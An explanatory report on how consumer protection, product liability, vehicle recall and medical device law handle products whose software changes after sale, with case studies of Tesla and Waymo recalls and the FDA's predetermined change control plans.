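# Consumer protection for products whose behaviour keeps changing after sale

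## How products change after sale, and what the law assumed

Consumer protection law gives people who buy and use goods rights against the businesses that make and sell them. It covers broken promises about quality, dangerous defects, injuries and misleading advertising. Legislators wrote most of its rules on goods for products that were finished when they reached the shop. A kettle, for example, wears out, but its maker does not alter it once someone has bought it. The makers of cars, thermostats, televisions and AI assistants can rewrite the software years after the sale, and some of these products also adapt to the home they are in.

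Europe is changing its product liability rules because of this. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products first supplied on the market after 8 December 2026. Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that in Germany the new rules cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December. The old rules still govern products first supplied earlier. They give an injured person up to ten years from first supply to bring a claim, so courts could receive new cases under them until late 2036.

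### Five kinds of change

The clearest example is the over-the-air update, a software change that the maker sends to a product over a network. A driver may park in the evening and find in the morning that the touchscreen has a new layout and the car brakes a little earlier. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, tells consumers that such updates are often free and can be critical for a product's smart features. An update can also cause a regression, which is a fault or loss of performance in something that worked before.

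A company can change how a smart speaker behaves without altering the device itself. The speaker sends a spoken command to the company's computers, where a model (a program trained on data) works out what the person wants. If the company replaces that model, every speaker may respond differently the next day. This kind of dependence is now common. An earlier print of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which includes the law's explanatory recitals, lists as examples voice assistants, live traffic data for navigation systems, and a remote service that regulates a fridge's temperature.

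On-site learning changes a product's behaviour using data the product collects in use. A thermostat records when a family gets up and goes out, so after a month two thermostats that were identical when sold heat their flats on different schedules. The manufacturer did not choose that difference and may not know about it.

Drift is a loss of performance that happens because the world or the users have changed while the software has not. Suppose a doorbell camera announces parcels, and its maker trained it on brown cardboard boxes. If the local couriers switch to grey plastic bags, the doorbell starts to miss deliveries, even though its software is identical to what the buyer paid for.

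A maker can also stop sending updates or switch off a remote service. A connected product may then lose its smart functions, become insecure or stop working altogether, according to the FTC's *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting* (2024). FTC staff looked at the manufacturers' web pages for 184 connected products, from light bulbs to blood glucose monitors, and found that 163 of the pages gave no support period or end date. One page indicated "lifetime" support for a device whose security updates had stopped in 2021, according to another page on the same maker's site. Staff spent at most three minutes on each page and did not open manuals or terms of use, so the figure measures what a shopper would readily find. Some of those makers had published an end date elsewhere.

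Much of the legal difficulty lies in determining who acted and when. With an update or a new remote model, the maker acted, and its records will show the date. With drift, nobody altered the product. On-site learning falls awkwardly between these cases, because the maker built the capacity to learn and the household supplied the data. When support ends, the buyer complains that the maker stopped acting.

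### Four bodies of law

Sales and warranty law entitles buyers to the product they were promised. Under EU law, the product must match the contract and whatever else a buyer may reasonably expect, a requirement called conformity. If it does not, the buyer can ask the seller, often a shop that did not write the software, for repair or replacement, and in some cases for a lower price or an end to the contract. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 1999/44/EC* (1999) made the seller liable for any lack of conformity that existed when the goods were delivered. Their *Directive (EU) 2019/771* (2019), which replaced it, keeps this as the general rule. The seller is liable for faults that appear within two years of delivery, and the directive presumes that a fault appearing in the first year existed at delivery. It also requires the seller to ensure that buyers of goods with digital elements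 get updates. A paper by the Council of the EU lists this duty among the major innovations over the 1999 rules.

American sales law is stricter about the date. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that New York has enacted, a breach of warranty occurs when the seller tenders delivery, and the buyer has four years from then to sue, even if they don't discover the breach in that time. The New York State Senate's *Statute of Limitations in Contracts for Sale* (2014) gives the text, which makes an exception for warranties that explicitly cover future performance.

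Recall law removes dangers through formal campaigns that notify owners of a safety defect and remedy it by repair, replacement, refund or update. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees car recalls, which are required when a defect creates an unreasonable safety risk. Manufacturers must then notify owners, and they usually fix the fault for free, according to *Vehicle Safety* (2024), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Owners do not always respond. NHTSA reported in 2021 that 69 percent of the passenger vehicles recalled in 2018 had been repaired. Its officials have since told the GAO that over-the-air updates can fix a growing number of recalls without the owner having to take the car in.

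Of the four bodies of law, recall law depends least on the day of sale, because a recall can start when a danger comes to light years later. But it does assume that products share a flaw if they share a design or a production line, so a typical recall covers a batch, such as all cars of one model built between two dates.

Product liability compensates people for injury. In the EU it is strict, which means that someone harmed by a defective product does not have to prove that the maker was careless. Nor do they have to be the buyer. A European Commission evaluation reproduced by EU Monitor describes the regime as separate from liability under a contract, so a guest can claim as well as the owner. In the US, the test again depends on the product's condition when it was sold. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US case law, a product is defective when it has a flaw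 in manufacture, design or warnings "at the time of sale or distribution", a passage quoted in CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of an open law textbook.

The FTC staff paper sets out the American tests for deceptive and unfair practices. A statement or omission is deceptive if it matters to the purchase and is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to them or to competition. Deception cases about goods mostly depend on what the buyer saw or heard before paying. Similarly, the FTC notes that a separate statute requires sellers to let buyers see any written warranty on a product costing more than $15 before the sale. The wording of the unfairness test does not limit it to what happens before the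 sale, and the staff paper suggests that a failure to supply updates might meet it, though the staff's opinion does not bind courts.

### Why a fixed moment suited a kettle

The clearest statement of the old assumption is the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985), the product liability law that the 2024 directive replaces. It hangs four separate things on the day the producer put the product into circulation:

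- The safety that a person is entitled to expect depends on, among other circumstances, the time of circulation.
- The producer escapes liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist at that time, or came into being afterwards.
- The producer also escapes by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at that time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Lawyers call this the development risk defence.
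- The injured person's rights expire ten years after that date.

A kettle illustrates the defence for later defects. It leaves the factory with a sound cord and switch. Over the next six years, its owner lets limescale build up and drops it twice, and a cousin replaces the cord with a thinner one. Then it gives someone a shock. The manufacturer could not have seen or prevented any of this. Making the manufacturer pay would turn it into an insurer of other people's handling, and buyers of new kettles would bear the cost through higher prices.

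The rule is not especially lenient on producers, because the burden of proof lies with the maker, who has the drawings and test records and can use another kettle from the same batch to show what the design was like. A hidden weakness counts as present from the start, so the maker is still responsible for a bad weld that gives way in the fourth year. The directive's preamble refers to a fair apportionment of risk and justifies the ten-year limit on the ground that products age while safety standards rise.

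All of this assumes that the maker no longer controls a product after selling it, as is true of a kettle. The recitals of the 2024 directive state that a product normally leaves the manufacturer's control when it is first supplied, but that digital technology lets manufacturers keep control after that. If the maker can still change the product, fairness favours holding it responsible, at least for the changes it sends itself. It is less clear what fairness requires when a product has learned something from its owner.

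### One robot, one update, a month of learning

In a hypothetical example, two neighbours each buy a household robot in January that clears kitchen counters and loads the dishwasher. The advertising describes it as gentle with everything in the kitchen, which is true when they buy it.

In February the maker sends an over-the-air update that makes the arm faster. Most owners are pleased. But the robot can no longer load one old type of cutlery basket, which one of the neighbours has.

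Two neighbours have the same model of robot with the same software, and during March both robots learn in their owners' homes. One neighbour has small children, and her counter is covered in plastic cups. Her robot learns to sweep light objects aside to save time. In April it sweeps aside a nearly empty kettle that is still hot, and the water scalds her foot. The other neighbour keeps her counters bare, and her robot has never swept anything aside.

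The owner of the old cutlery basket turns to sales law, under which the robot must be as promised. It was as promised on the day of delivery. Because the fault appeared within a year, EU law presumes that it was there from the start, but the seller can use the update record to show that it was not. Two questions remain that did not arise under the 1999 rules. When must the robot be as promised, and does a duty to supply updates that keep a product in conformity also cover an update that spoils it?

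A safety regulator that hears about the scald has to decide which robots are dangerous. The regulator can't identify them by version number, because the harmless robot next door has the same one. It could recall every unit because any of them could learn the habit, or recall only the units that have learned it, if the maker can find them. In either case the likely remedy is another update, even though the last update broke something.

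The injured owner's main route is product liability, but it is unclear how the 1985 rules apply. The maker argues that no robot left the factory with a habit of sweeping, so the defect arose afterwards. She answers that the defect was a learning system with no safeguard against hot liquids, which the robot already had in January. Both accounts fit the facts. Hers seems better, since a design that can turn dangerous in an ordinary family kitchen looks much like the bad weld. But the February update, which made the arm faster, complicates her answer. If the update is what made sweeping worth learning, the dangerous combination did not exist in January, and the maker has the defence even though it created the danger.

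The word "gentle" was true when both neighbours read it, so whether the maker misled them depends on what it left out and whether it had any idea in January how a month among plastic cups might change the product. The rules on deception cover statements and omissions that affected the purchase, and behaviour that developed in March is hard to treat as either.

### Five views and four questions

Lawmakers and scholars have answered these puzzles in different ways, and most of the answers belong to one of five views:

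- Makers should be free to change their products, and the state should order a recall when one proves unsafe, as with vehicles in the United States.
- Where a failure can cost lives, a regulator should authorise changes before the maker introduces them, as medical device law does, sometimes for a whole plan of future changes at once.
- The maker should remain strictly liable for as long as it controls the product, which is the principle of the 2024 EU directive.
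- Buyers should have a lasting right to the product they were promised, with the updates it needs, as in EU sales law.
- Makers should pay for harm when they have been careless, and warnings and contract terms should settle the rest.

A legal system can adopt several of these rules at once, as the EU already does by combining strict liability with a right to updates. People disagree about which rule should be the main one, and the disagreement depends on four questions.

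In law, a substantial modification is a change so large that it makes a new product. Under the 2024 directive, such a change starts a new ten-year period. Someone who makes the change without the original maker's involvement and then supplies the product to others can count as its manufacturer.

The case for letting makers update products freely and recall the failures depends on most updates making products safer. The case for requiring approval before an update is released is stronger if updates often make products less safe, or if the harm is severe when they do.

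The 1985 directive requires the claimant to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but an injured person may struggle to prove which version of the software caused the harm. By the time the robot's owner finds a lawyer, her robot may have received two more updates, and the maker's servers may hold the only copy of the software that was running when it swept the kettle off the counter.

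Liability could make firms update their products more or less. A maker that stays liable for as long as it can send updates has good reason to send careful ones, but also a reason to give up the ability to send them.

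## Letting makers change products freely and recalling those that prove unsafe

American vehicle law comes closest to letting makers change their products freely. A carmaker can send an update that changes the steering or the driving software of cars already on the road without first asking NHTSA or showing anyone its test results, but it must recall any vehicle that turns out to have a safety defect.

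### The case for free change

The main advantage of letting makers change products freely is speed. Software that brakes earlier for pedestrians does more good if it is released this month than next year, and if every update needed approval, urgent repairs would have to wait too. On 20 April 2026 an empty taxi belonging to Waymo, the driverless car company owned by Alphabet, detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit but drove on at reduced speed. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company restricted its whole fleet that same day, ruling out times and places with a raised risk of flooding on fast roads. An approval procedure would have to be very quick to allow a same-day response.

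Letting makers change products freely also means the regulator doesn't have to guess which updates are dangerous. A large fleet of cars soon meets thousands of situations that engineers didn't think to test, and a problem in any of them can prompt a recall. If every update needed approval in advance, experts would have to spend time reviewing changes to map colours and menu layouts.

Remote fixes can also reach nearly every recalled car. In early 2025 Tesla recalled about 376,000 cars that could lose their power steering assistance. Quartz (2026) reports that Tesla fixed the fault with a remote software update and that NHTSA closed its investigation in June 2026. All but 758 of the cars had received the fix by the first progress report listed in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V092* (2026).

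The bargain is a poor one, though, if dangers come to light only after people have died, or if the remedy doesn't work.

### How a recall works

Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. Unlike European authorities, NHTSA does not approve cars before they go on sale, though it can check a certificate later. On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a few self-certified Cybercabs, which have no permanent steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened an audit of the data behind the certificate the same day, according to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

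An update sent after the sale needs no new certificate. The Act forbids makers from knowingly disabling equipment that a safety standard requires, but few of the standards cover how driving software behaves, so a maker can rewrite most of that software without any standard applying to the change.

The recall procedure starts when someone suspects a defect. The Act's definition covers defects in "performance, construction, a component, or material", which is broad enough to include software that behaves badly as well as steel that cracks. Makers monitor their own cars, and NHTSA collects complaints and crash reports. Outsiders can also ask the agency to investigate. In September 2026, a petitioner sent it three links to video footage and asked it to investigate Tesla's driverless taxis for speeding in school zones. According to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026),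 the agency opened a review 16 days later to decide whether to grant the petition.

A full investigation usually has two stages, a preliminary evaluation and a deeper engineering analysis. Some investigations end without a recall. NHTSA dropped an inquiry it had opened in 2022 into unexpected braking in Tesla vehicles because the cars had shown little hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

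Once a maker decides that a defect creates an unreasonable safety risk, it has five working days to send NHTSA a defect report, which the agency publishes. The report identifies the vehicles and describes the danger, how the maker learned of it and what the maker will do. NHTSA holds that this duty also applies to a maker that should have reached that decision but didn't. If the maker refuses to act, the agency can order a recall after hearing the maker's side, and the maker can challenge the order in court, though disputes seldom go that far.

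The maker then writes to the owners, normally within 60 days, and remedies the defect free of charge. The maker chooses whether to repair the vehicle, replace it or refund the price less depreciation. If it chooses repair but does not repair the vehicle adequately within a reasonable time, it has to replace the vehicle or give that refund. The right to a free remedy ends 15 years after the first sale.

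The maker then files progress reports for several years. In *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a letter to Waymo, NHTSA asks for eight quarterly reports and then three annual ones. The reports count the vehicles that have received the remedy but don't show whether it works. When NHTSA has doubts about whether a remedy works, it opens a recall query. It can then demand data from the maker, test vehicles itself and press for a new or wider recall. Opening a query does not mean that NHTSA has found the remedy inadequate.

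### When an update is legally a recall

The Act requires makers to notify owners of a defect and remedy it, whether or not the car has to be returned. A remote software update that removes an unreasonable safety risk therefore needs a defect report, letters to owners and progress reports, just as a new brake hose would, while an update that only improves battery range does not. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, complained in February 2023 that it was outdated and wrong to call a remote software update a recall. The word may be inaccurate, since owners don't have to bring their cars in.

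The hard cases concern how much risk is unreasonable. Tesla's Actually Smart Summon feature lets owners move their cars around a parking area with a phone. NHTSA had reports of about 100 crashes involving the feature, but closed its investigation of nearly 2.6 million vehicles in April 2026, after Tesla had updated the software. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that the agency did so because the crashes had mostly happened at low speed, with minor damage to property and no injuries. A maker can apparently repair without a recall a fault that does so little harm.

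A company that finds a serious defect may therefore be tempted to send out the fix without filing a defect report. Most owners would get a safer car, and the company would avoid bad publicity. But owners would not learn that the previous version was dangerous, so those who had been putting off updates would have no special reason to install this one. Nobody outside the company would know how many cars had the fix, and NHTSA would have no declared remedy to check.

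A maker that fixes a safety defect without telling NHTSA has broken its duty to report. The agency can seek civil penalties, but it may first ask the maker to explain. In October 2021 it asked Tesla why the company had sent its cars a safety improvement for Autopilot, its driver assistance system, without a recall. Teslarati covered the exchange in *NHTSA wants Tesla to explain why it improved Autopilot safety without issuing a recall*. NHTSA was already investigating Autopilot, and two years later that investigation led to one of the largest recalls of the software era.

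### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car in front, with automatic lane-keeping steering. The driver is supposed to supervise it at all times. NHTSA began investigating in 2021 after 11 reports of Teslas on Autopilot hitting parked emergency vehicles (Krisher, 2024, *U.S. investigators ask Tesla why there have been 20 crashes*).

By the end of August 2023 NHTSA had 956 Tesla crashes to examine. It set aside 489 because there was too little data, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was unrelated for some other reason. The agency's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) divides the remaining 467 into three groups. In 211 crashes the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 145 the car left a slippery road. In the other 111 it left the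 road after the driver had accidentally cancelled the automatic steering. The 467 crashes killed 14 people and injured 54.

NHTSA concluded that Autopilot encouraged drivers to trust it because it was easy to switch on and did so much of the driving, but that its controls did too little to keep them watching the road. The agency called this a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do. On 12 December 2023 Tesla filed recall 23V838, which covered 2,031,220 cars. Tesla described the defect more cautiously, saying that the controls might not be prominent or extensive enough to stop drivers from misusing the system.

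No part had broken. The defect lay in the way people could be expected to behave with the system, and Tesla tried to change that behaviour with a remedy in five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) sets out:

- Drivers got the option of starting Autopilot with a single pull. With this option on, an accidental tug at the wheel cancels the cruise control together with the steering, and the car slows enough for the driver to notice.
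- Away from highways, Autopilot became stricter about the driver's attention on the approach to traffic controls.
- The car monitored the driver more closely just after Autopilot came on.
- Drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings lost Autopilot for a week.
- On two models, the warning text became larger and moved up the screen.

Tesla started sending the software in December. Letters to owners followed from 10 February 2024, 60 days after the filing. By the end of 2025, nearly 99 percent of the cars had the remedy, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

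NHTSA closed its investigation on 25 April 2024 and opened a recall query, RQ24009, the same day. The opening document, NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), lists 20 crashes in cars that already had the remedy, none with a recorded injury. All three earlier patterns recurred. Nine cars hit something in front of them, six lost grip, and in five the driver accidentally cancelled the automated steering.

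Twenty crashes in about four months among some two million cars do not prove that the remedy failed, because it could have prevented half of all such crashes and still left 20. NHTSA would have to compare crashes per mile with and without the new software, and it asked Tesla for the weekly mileage for each. Even then, the crash reports might be incomplete.

Tesla had recalled two million cars to make drivers pay attention. To test the update, staff at the agency's research centre covered the cabin camera, which Autopilot uses to watch the driver, and compared the car's warnings before and after the update. They found no difference in when the warnings began, though the test covered only that condition.

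The single-pull option was off by default on cars already on the road. Owners had to find it in a menu, and NHTSA's testers discovered that drivers could switch it off again, even while the car was moving. Yet this was the part of the remedy aimed at accidental cancellation, the pattern behind 111 of the original crashes. Tesla may have left it off because drivers used to starting Autopilot with two pulls could find a sudden change confusing. But Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Krisher that Tesla had tried to do as little as it could get away with, and that other carmakers would copy it unless NHTSA responded forcefully.

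Tesla had also already adjusted the closer monitoring that was part of the remedy, changing its sensitivity and the period over which it sampled the driver's behaviour. Unlike a mechanic's repair, a software remedy can be altered by the maker in any later update, so the version NHTSA tests and approves may not be the one in the cars two months later. Tesla had also sent out two safety updates that it left out of the recall, one meant to reduce crashes on wet roads and the other to reduce high-speed collisions in turning lanes. Both related to problems that NHTSA had raised before the recall. The agency asked Tesla whether it intended to file recalls for these updates too and, if not, on what grounds.

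Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, took some comfort from the query. "As clunky as our government is, the feedback loop is working," she told Krisher. NHTSA spotted the possible weakness within five months. According to the safety experts in the same article, it could then have demanded further remedies, limited the roads on which Autopilot works or had the system switched off until Tesla fixed it. But the query's status in December 2026 is uncertain. No closing document has come to light, which is weak evidence that it is still open. If it is, it has lasted more than two and a half years.

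Tesla needed only weeks to send its software to most of the fleet, but more than two years passed between the first investigation and an admitted defect. Remote updates do not shorten that earlier stage, so the argument from speed applies only to sending out the software.

### Driverless taxis whose maker owns the fleet

Waymo's taxis are close to an ideal case for this view. The company writes the driving software, owns the cars and monitors them on the road, so it can find a fault and replace the software without relying on any other owner to act.

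In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses, and it had caused no known trouble around stopped school buses until it was combined with the new predictions. A taxi that had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights could now calculate that it was in the bus's way, and drive on while children might be crossing. Engineers could easily miss this regression if they looked at either piece of software alone, although a stopped school bus is one of the first situations an outside examiner might have tried.

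Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) dates the first known incident to 22 September and states that the company's engineers traced the cause in October. Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October, according to the agency's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo decided on an urgent fix on 30 October and had installed it in all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November, according to the recall report.

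The question of a recall came up only after that. On 24 November the NHTSA official Topka (2025) asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had a suitable software fix, and whether it had stopped driving in Austin while children were being picked up and dropped off, as the city's school district had requested. Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on 2 December, after reviewing, among other things, how often human drivers pass school buses improperly. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company considered its fixes sufficient and would not suspend service near schools. Waymo filed the defect report on 10 December, 23 days after the last car had received the remedy. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

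If the aim is to get dangerous software off the road, it made sense for Waymo to protect children before finishing its paperwork. But the recall no longer served the original purpose of recalls. Waymo sent no letters because it owned every car, and the law does not require a maker to notify the passengers and schoolchildren who were at risk. The recall did put the company's account of the fault on the public record and give NHTSA a declared remedy to check.

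*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reported that in January 2026 the Austin school district counted 24 school bus violations, the latest on 12 January. On 6 November NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified came after the date Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one violation the Austin district documented, a taxi stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

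Most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after the fix, but the rate may still have fallen a good deal, because the faulty software was in wide use for about two months, while NHTSA's investigation stayed open for almost a year after the fix. The public cannot calculate the change because NHTSA has marked the totals as confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out. Waymo told reporters that it had received no citations since March. Still, cars with the fix kept passing school buses for at least some weeks. Either the fix was incomplete or the cars had another fault with the same effect, and the query is meant to establish which.

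Waymo has since issued more recalls. It recalled 3,791 vehicles after the flooded road incident in April 2026, and 3,871 in June because they might enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed. On 30 November, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported recalls of all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, because they had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The closed-lane problem sounds much like the one in June.

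Waymo had not finished a repair when it filed the flood recall in May or the construction zone recall in June. It had instead limited where and when its taxis could drive. NHTSA replied to the flood recall that the company still had to describe the remedy in an amended report. A company that owns its whole fleet can impose such driving limits more easily than a carmaker, which would have trouble getting two million private owners to stay off the freeway until further notice.

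Waymo's run of recalls does not show whether its software is bad or its reporting is good, since a company that looks harder for faults and files more readily will also have more recalls. The defect reports do show that the company found these faults on public roads, among people who had not agreed to take part in a test. Supporters of free change have to accept that drawback. They can fairly reply that no collision occurred in the school bus cases covered by the 2025 recall, and that human drivers pass school buses too.

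Recall law has adapted well to defects that can be traced to software versions. In the school bus recall, Waymo gave the release dates of two software versions as the "production dates", and every car running the software in between was defective. This works because all cars with the same version behave alike, so it would not work for the neighbours' two kitchen robots, which ran the same version but had learned to behave differently.

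### Recalls under EU product safety law

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since 13 December 2024, deals with that problem more directly. It covers consumer products except where more specific EU rules apply, as they do for cars. Like American vehicle law, it lets makers sell without prior approval and requires them to act if a product proves dangerous. But it also lists factors for judging whether a product is safe, including, where the nature of the product calls for it, its "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities".

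A maker's risk analysis before sale therefore has to cover what a robot might learn. If a robot could foreseeably learn to sweep a hot kettle off a counter, an authority can treat the whole model as unsafe, including units that have never done so. The authority doesn't have to wait until someone is scalded or find out which robots have learned the behaviour. The rule helps less with behaviour that nobody could have foreseen, and the regulation doesn't specify how an authority should test a product whose behaviour depends on the home it is in.

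European buyers also have more say over the remedy. In a recall, the business responsible must offer a choice between at least two of repair, replacement and a refund, and the refund must be at least the price paid. American law leaves the choice to the maker and allows it to deduct depreciation from a refund. Under a rule like the European one, an owner who distrusted a software fix might be able to ask for a refund instead.

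It is doubtful that this would happen often with updates. The business may offer a single remedy if the others are impossible or would impose disproportionate costs, and a new robot will usually seem disproportionately expensive compared with an update that costs almost nothing to send. Consumers are still entitled to a refund if the business fails to complete the repair within a reasonable time and without significant inconvenience.

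The regulation defines a recall as a measure aimed at getting back a product that consumers already have. An over-the-air fix leaves the robot in the kitchen, so a maker could argue that it has not carried out a recall and does not have to offer consumers a choice of remedies.

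## Authorising changes before they are made

A recall starts after a dangerous product has reached people, which is too late for some products. American law therefore generally requires the maker of a medical device to get permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making an important change.

### Why someone independent should look first

Suppose a hospital uses software that reads an intensive care patient's heart trace, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. An update makes it miss some cases that the previous version would have caught. The software doesn't crash, and the nurses don't know that an alarm should have sounded. Because the patients were already gravely ill, the extra deaths look like ordinary deaths in intensive care. Only a careful statistical study would find them, and nobody has a particular reason to start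 one.

Allowing changes without prior approval works tolerably well for cars because their faults usually show in public. Waymo's school bus fault led to traffic citations and news reports within weeks. When a medical device misses an alarm or a tumour, there is no such public evidence. A bad over-the-air update also reaches every device quickly, so many patients may be exposed before anyone suspects a problem.

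A company that has spent months on an update wants to release it, and if it chooses its tests after seeing the results, it can usually find one that the update passes. It can't do this if a regulator has agreed the test and the pass mark beforehand, even if the regulator never looks at the finished update.

Authorising changes beforehand causes the delay that supporters of free change warn about. Since 2019 the FDA has been looking for a way to shorten that delay while keeping the independent check.

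### The American test for a new application

AI medical devices reach the American market by three main routes. The riskiest need premarket approval, which requires evidence of safety and effectiveness. More commonly, the maker seeks 510(k) clearance by showing that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. De Novo classification is for new kinds of device that carry less risk but have no such equivalent. Many low-risk devices are exempt from review, according to *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*.

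FDA's guidance for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), sets out the rules on later changes. A cleared device needs a new 510(k) if a change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or alters its intended use in a major way. The test for an approved device is stricter, and with some exceptions, any change that affects safety or effectiveness needs a supplementary application.

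The word "could" makes the test for cleared devices broad. The FDA does not have to show that a change is harmful, and improvements count too, because software that finds more tumours after an update has become more effective. But the maker is the first to judge whether a change to a cleared device needs an application. If it decides the change is too small, it documents the change in its own records and makes it without applying.

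Makers of AI devices have trouble calling their changes small, because retraining a model on new data can alter its output for any patient. A device that kept learning in use would move steadily further from the version the FDA had reviewed. Most early AI devices were therefore "locked", meaning that the maker froze the trained model before selling it, so the same input always produced the same output. The FDA noted in a 2019 discussion paper that the AI devices it had authorised until then were typically locked.

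A locked device is still exposed to drift because its model cannot adjust when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts to treat older patients. The maker may have the data to correct the model, but could need to submit a new application for each correction. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* similarly criticises traditional validation for assuming that a system stays the same throughout its life.

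### The predetermined change control plan

In its 2019 paper, the FDA proposed that a maker could apply once for a set of future changes. Congress wrote the idea into law in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A maker with an authorised plan can carry out the changes in it without a new application, as long as the maker follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use. A cleared device must also remain substantially equivalent to the older device its clearance was based on. The FDA may require the plan to include labelling, performance requirements and a duty to notify if the device doesn't work as intended.

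Plans are optional, and the FDA reviews them as part of an application for the device. If the maker cannot resolve problems the agency finds in a plan, the agency may authorise the device once the maker withdraws the plan. The guidance recommends that each plan have three parts. Its recommendations are not binding, but a maker that departs from them must satisfy the same law another way.

The description of modifications lists the planned changes and the reason for each. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, so a promise to "improve performance over time" would be too vague. Suitable changes include retraining a model to make it more accurate, making it work with another brand of scanner, and adapting it to a group of patients for whom the maker previously had too little data.

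The modification protocol sets out how the maker will develop, test and release each change. It covers four subjects:

- **Data.** The maker explains how it will collect new data, from which patients and hospitals, and how it will establish the right answer in each case. It keeps test data away from the engineers who train the model, and that data should generally come from different sites. If the maker wants to use a test set more than once, the FDA may ask how it will stop its engineers from gradually learning what is in it.
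- **Retraining.** The maker identifies the parts of the software that may change, and the events that will trigger retraining, such as the arrival of a certain amount of new data or signs of drift.
- **Testing.** The maker fixes the measures, the statistical tests and the pass marks in advance. It compares each new version with the original device as well as the latest one, which guards against a loss of performance through many small changes. If a change fails and the maker can't resolve the failure, it records the result and does not release the change.
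- **Roll-out.** The maker describes how the update will reach devices, what users will learn about it and how the company will watch for harm afterwards. The FDA's list of questions includes whether there is a plan for returning devices to an earlier version.

In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of the changes. It compares the unchanged device with versions that each include one change, then considers how the changes affect one another and the effect of making them all. The assessment would be the natural place to catch a fault like Waymo's, which appeared only when two pieces of software worked together, but its writers would have to think of that combination.

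A maker will probably need a new application for a significant change outside its plan. If it releases the change without one, the device generally counts as "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can seek to have it seized or ask a court to stop its sale.

The FDA gives up a good deal of scrutiny in return for speed. The maker runs the tests and keeps the results in its own files. It summarises the changes in its next application, but the agency does not intend to review again whether they were adequate. The maker may also repeat a failed test if it finds that the cause of the failure had nothing to do with the plan. That leaves some room for argument, and a company that is keen to release an update has a reason to reach that conclusion.

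Because so much depends on the maker's internal quality controls, the FDA must refuse a plan for a device needing premarket approval if the maker's manufacturing controls break the quality rules. For a device seeking clearance, it can refuse on these grounds only if the failings could pose a serious risk to health. Section 515C also limits the damage that a poor change could do to later devices by requiring a competitor that claims equivalence to compare its product with the version that existed before any changes under the plan.

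### What users learn about the changes

For a device with a plan, the FDA recommends that the maker state on the label that the device uses machine learning, that it has an authorised plan, and that updates may alter its performance, its inputs or the way people use it. After an update, the maker should revise the label to describe the change, the data behind it and the device's current performance. The label should not include planned changes that the maker has not yet made, because users might think the device already has them.

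Except for trade secrets, the device's public summary should also outline the planned changes, the tests they must pass and how users will hear about them. Buyers of ordinary connected products get nothing comparable. In January, the owner of the kitchen robot had no document showing that its arm might become faster, or by how much.

Users may not be able to refuse an update. The FDA asks makers to consider whether users will be able to read the new label first or opt out, but it doesn't recommend an answer. Opting out would let a hospital keep an old version it trusts, but it would also leave several versions in use at once, which makes monitoring harder.

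### Changes to every device and changes to one

A plan must specify whether a change will be the same on every device, which the FDA calls a global change, or will differ between hospitals or patients, which it calls a local change. For a local change, the maker must explain which conditions at a site justify it. The plan must also specify whether people will make the change or the software will make it automatically. The FDA is willing to consider automatic changes, including continuous learning, but suggests that makers limit how much the software can change.

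One of the guidance's hypothetical examples is software that recommends settings for a ventilator. Its plan allows the maker to retrain the model for patients with a particular condition and to install the new version only at the sites concerned. The maker can do this without a new application if it follows the protocol. In a variation, the maker has to establish the right answers by a different method from the one in its protocol, so it needs a new application even though the plan lists the change itself.

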